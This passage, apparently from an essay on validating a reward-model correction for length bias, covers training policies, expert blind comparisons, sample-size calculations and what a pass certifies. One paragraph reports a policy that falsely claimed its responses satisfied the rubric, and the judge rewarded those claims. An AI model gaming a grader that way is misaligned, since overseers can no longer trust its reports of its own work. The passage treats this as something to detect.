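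The laboratory would then train two starting models from different developers, each with and without the correction, using several random seeds. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models because a correction's effect depends on the starting model. Best-of-N selection takes less compute, but it tests the correction only for that use. A correction can change the size of the rewards, so the laboratory should compare policies at similar KL divergences from their starting models as well as at the planned training settings.

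The laboratory would test all the policies on open-ended factual questions, maths problems and programming tasks with hidden tests. Finding no significant fall in accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a small test can easily miss a real one. If accuracy is about 60 per cent and hasn't really changed, ruling out a loss of 2 percentage points takes about 7,400 questions per policy, with 80 per cent power and a one-sided 5 per cent error rate. Automatic marking makes that many questions practical.

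The check would also measure features the correction wasn't meant to change, such as stated confidence, agreement with false claims, refusals, flattery and formatting. Programs can count headings and bullet points, but people should check a sample of the judgements about flattery or confidence.

Subject experts would then compare responses from policies trained on the corrected and uncorrected rewards. They would need access to sources and enough time to check claims, and they would not be told which policy wrote each response. Some comparisons would use the responses as the policies write them, and others would use responses of similar length.

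The laboratory could match lengths by giving both policies the same word limit, as in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*. That paper's benchmark counts any response over the limit as a loss, which mixes obedience with quality. One version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limits almost half the time, so the laboratory should report violations separately. The two sets of comparisons help explain each other:

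| Corrected policy at natural length | At matched length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Wins | The content improved |
| Wins | Loses | Experts liked the new length, but the content got worse |
| Loses | Wins | The correction removed useful length |
| Loses | Loses | The content got worse |

Finally, the laboratory would search the new responses for changes nobody had listed. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose responses increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. The judge could score these statements highly. A list limited to length, confidence and flattery would have missed this change. An automated search could propose such differences, and the laboratory could confirm them on responses the search hadn't used. Experts would then decide whether each difference makes responses better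 or worse.

### How many comparisons it would take

Suppose the correction raises the corrected policy's true win rate from 50 to 53 per cent. The number of comparisons needed to detect this is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}180$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison between equally good policies. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 780 comparisons, so a benchmark with 805 instructions, like AlpacaEval, is large enough. It would detect a 3-point difference only about 40 per cent of the time.

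The calculation assumes independent comparisons, so each should use a different prompt. If three experts judge every pair and their votes have a correlation of 0.3, the three votes carry about as much information as 1.9 independent votes. The laboratory would then need about 1,160 pairs, or nearly 3,500 judgements.

Testing two starting models at both natural and matched length takes four sets of 2,180 comparisons, or 8,720 in total. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,180 hours of expert work, more than a year for one full-time person. This is expensive for an academic group but affordable for a company that trains large models.

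Differences between training runs could matter more than the number of comparisons. Suppose the win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the laboratory divides 2,180 comparisons among four seeds. Its chance of detecting a 3-point improvement would fall from 80 per cent to below 40 per cent. Extra comparisons wouldn't help much, so the laboratory would have to train more policies.

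### What a pass would certify

A correction would pass if, for both starting models, experts preferred the corrected policy at natural length and didn't find its content worse at matched length. It would also have to avoid any unacceptable loss of checkable accuracy and any harmful change in other features, whether declared beforehand or found in the search. Passing would be strong evidence that the correction made those policies better in experts' considered judgement, on those kinds of prompt and at that strength of optimisation. It wouldn't show that the corrected score is right for every response, because the score could still depend somewhat on length without leading these policies to exploit it.

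Two starting models can't represent every model that a developer might train later. Stronger optimisation could also bring out rare errors that the test never sampled. If the developer changes the training prompts or combines the reward with another signal, it would need to rerun at least part of the test.

Experts can also share a bias that time and access to sources don't remove. For example, doctors may all prefer the cautious wording common in their profession, even if patients understand it poorly. The laboratory could check for this by asking patients to use the advice and measuring what they understood. That measurement wouldn't depend on whether the experts or the reward model liked the wording.
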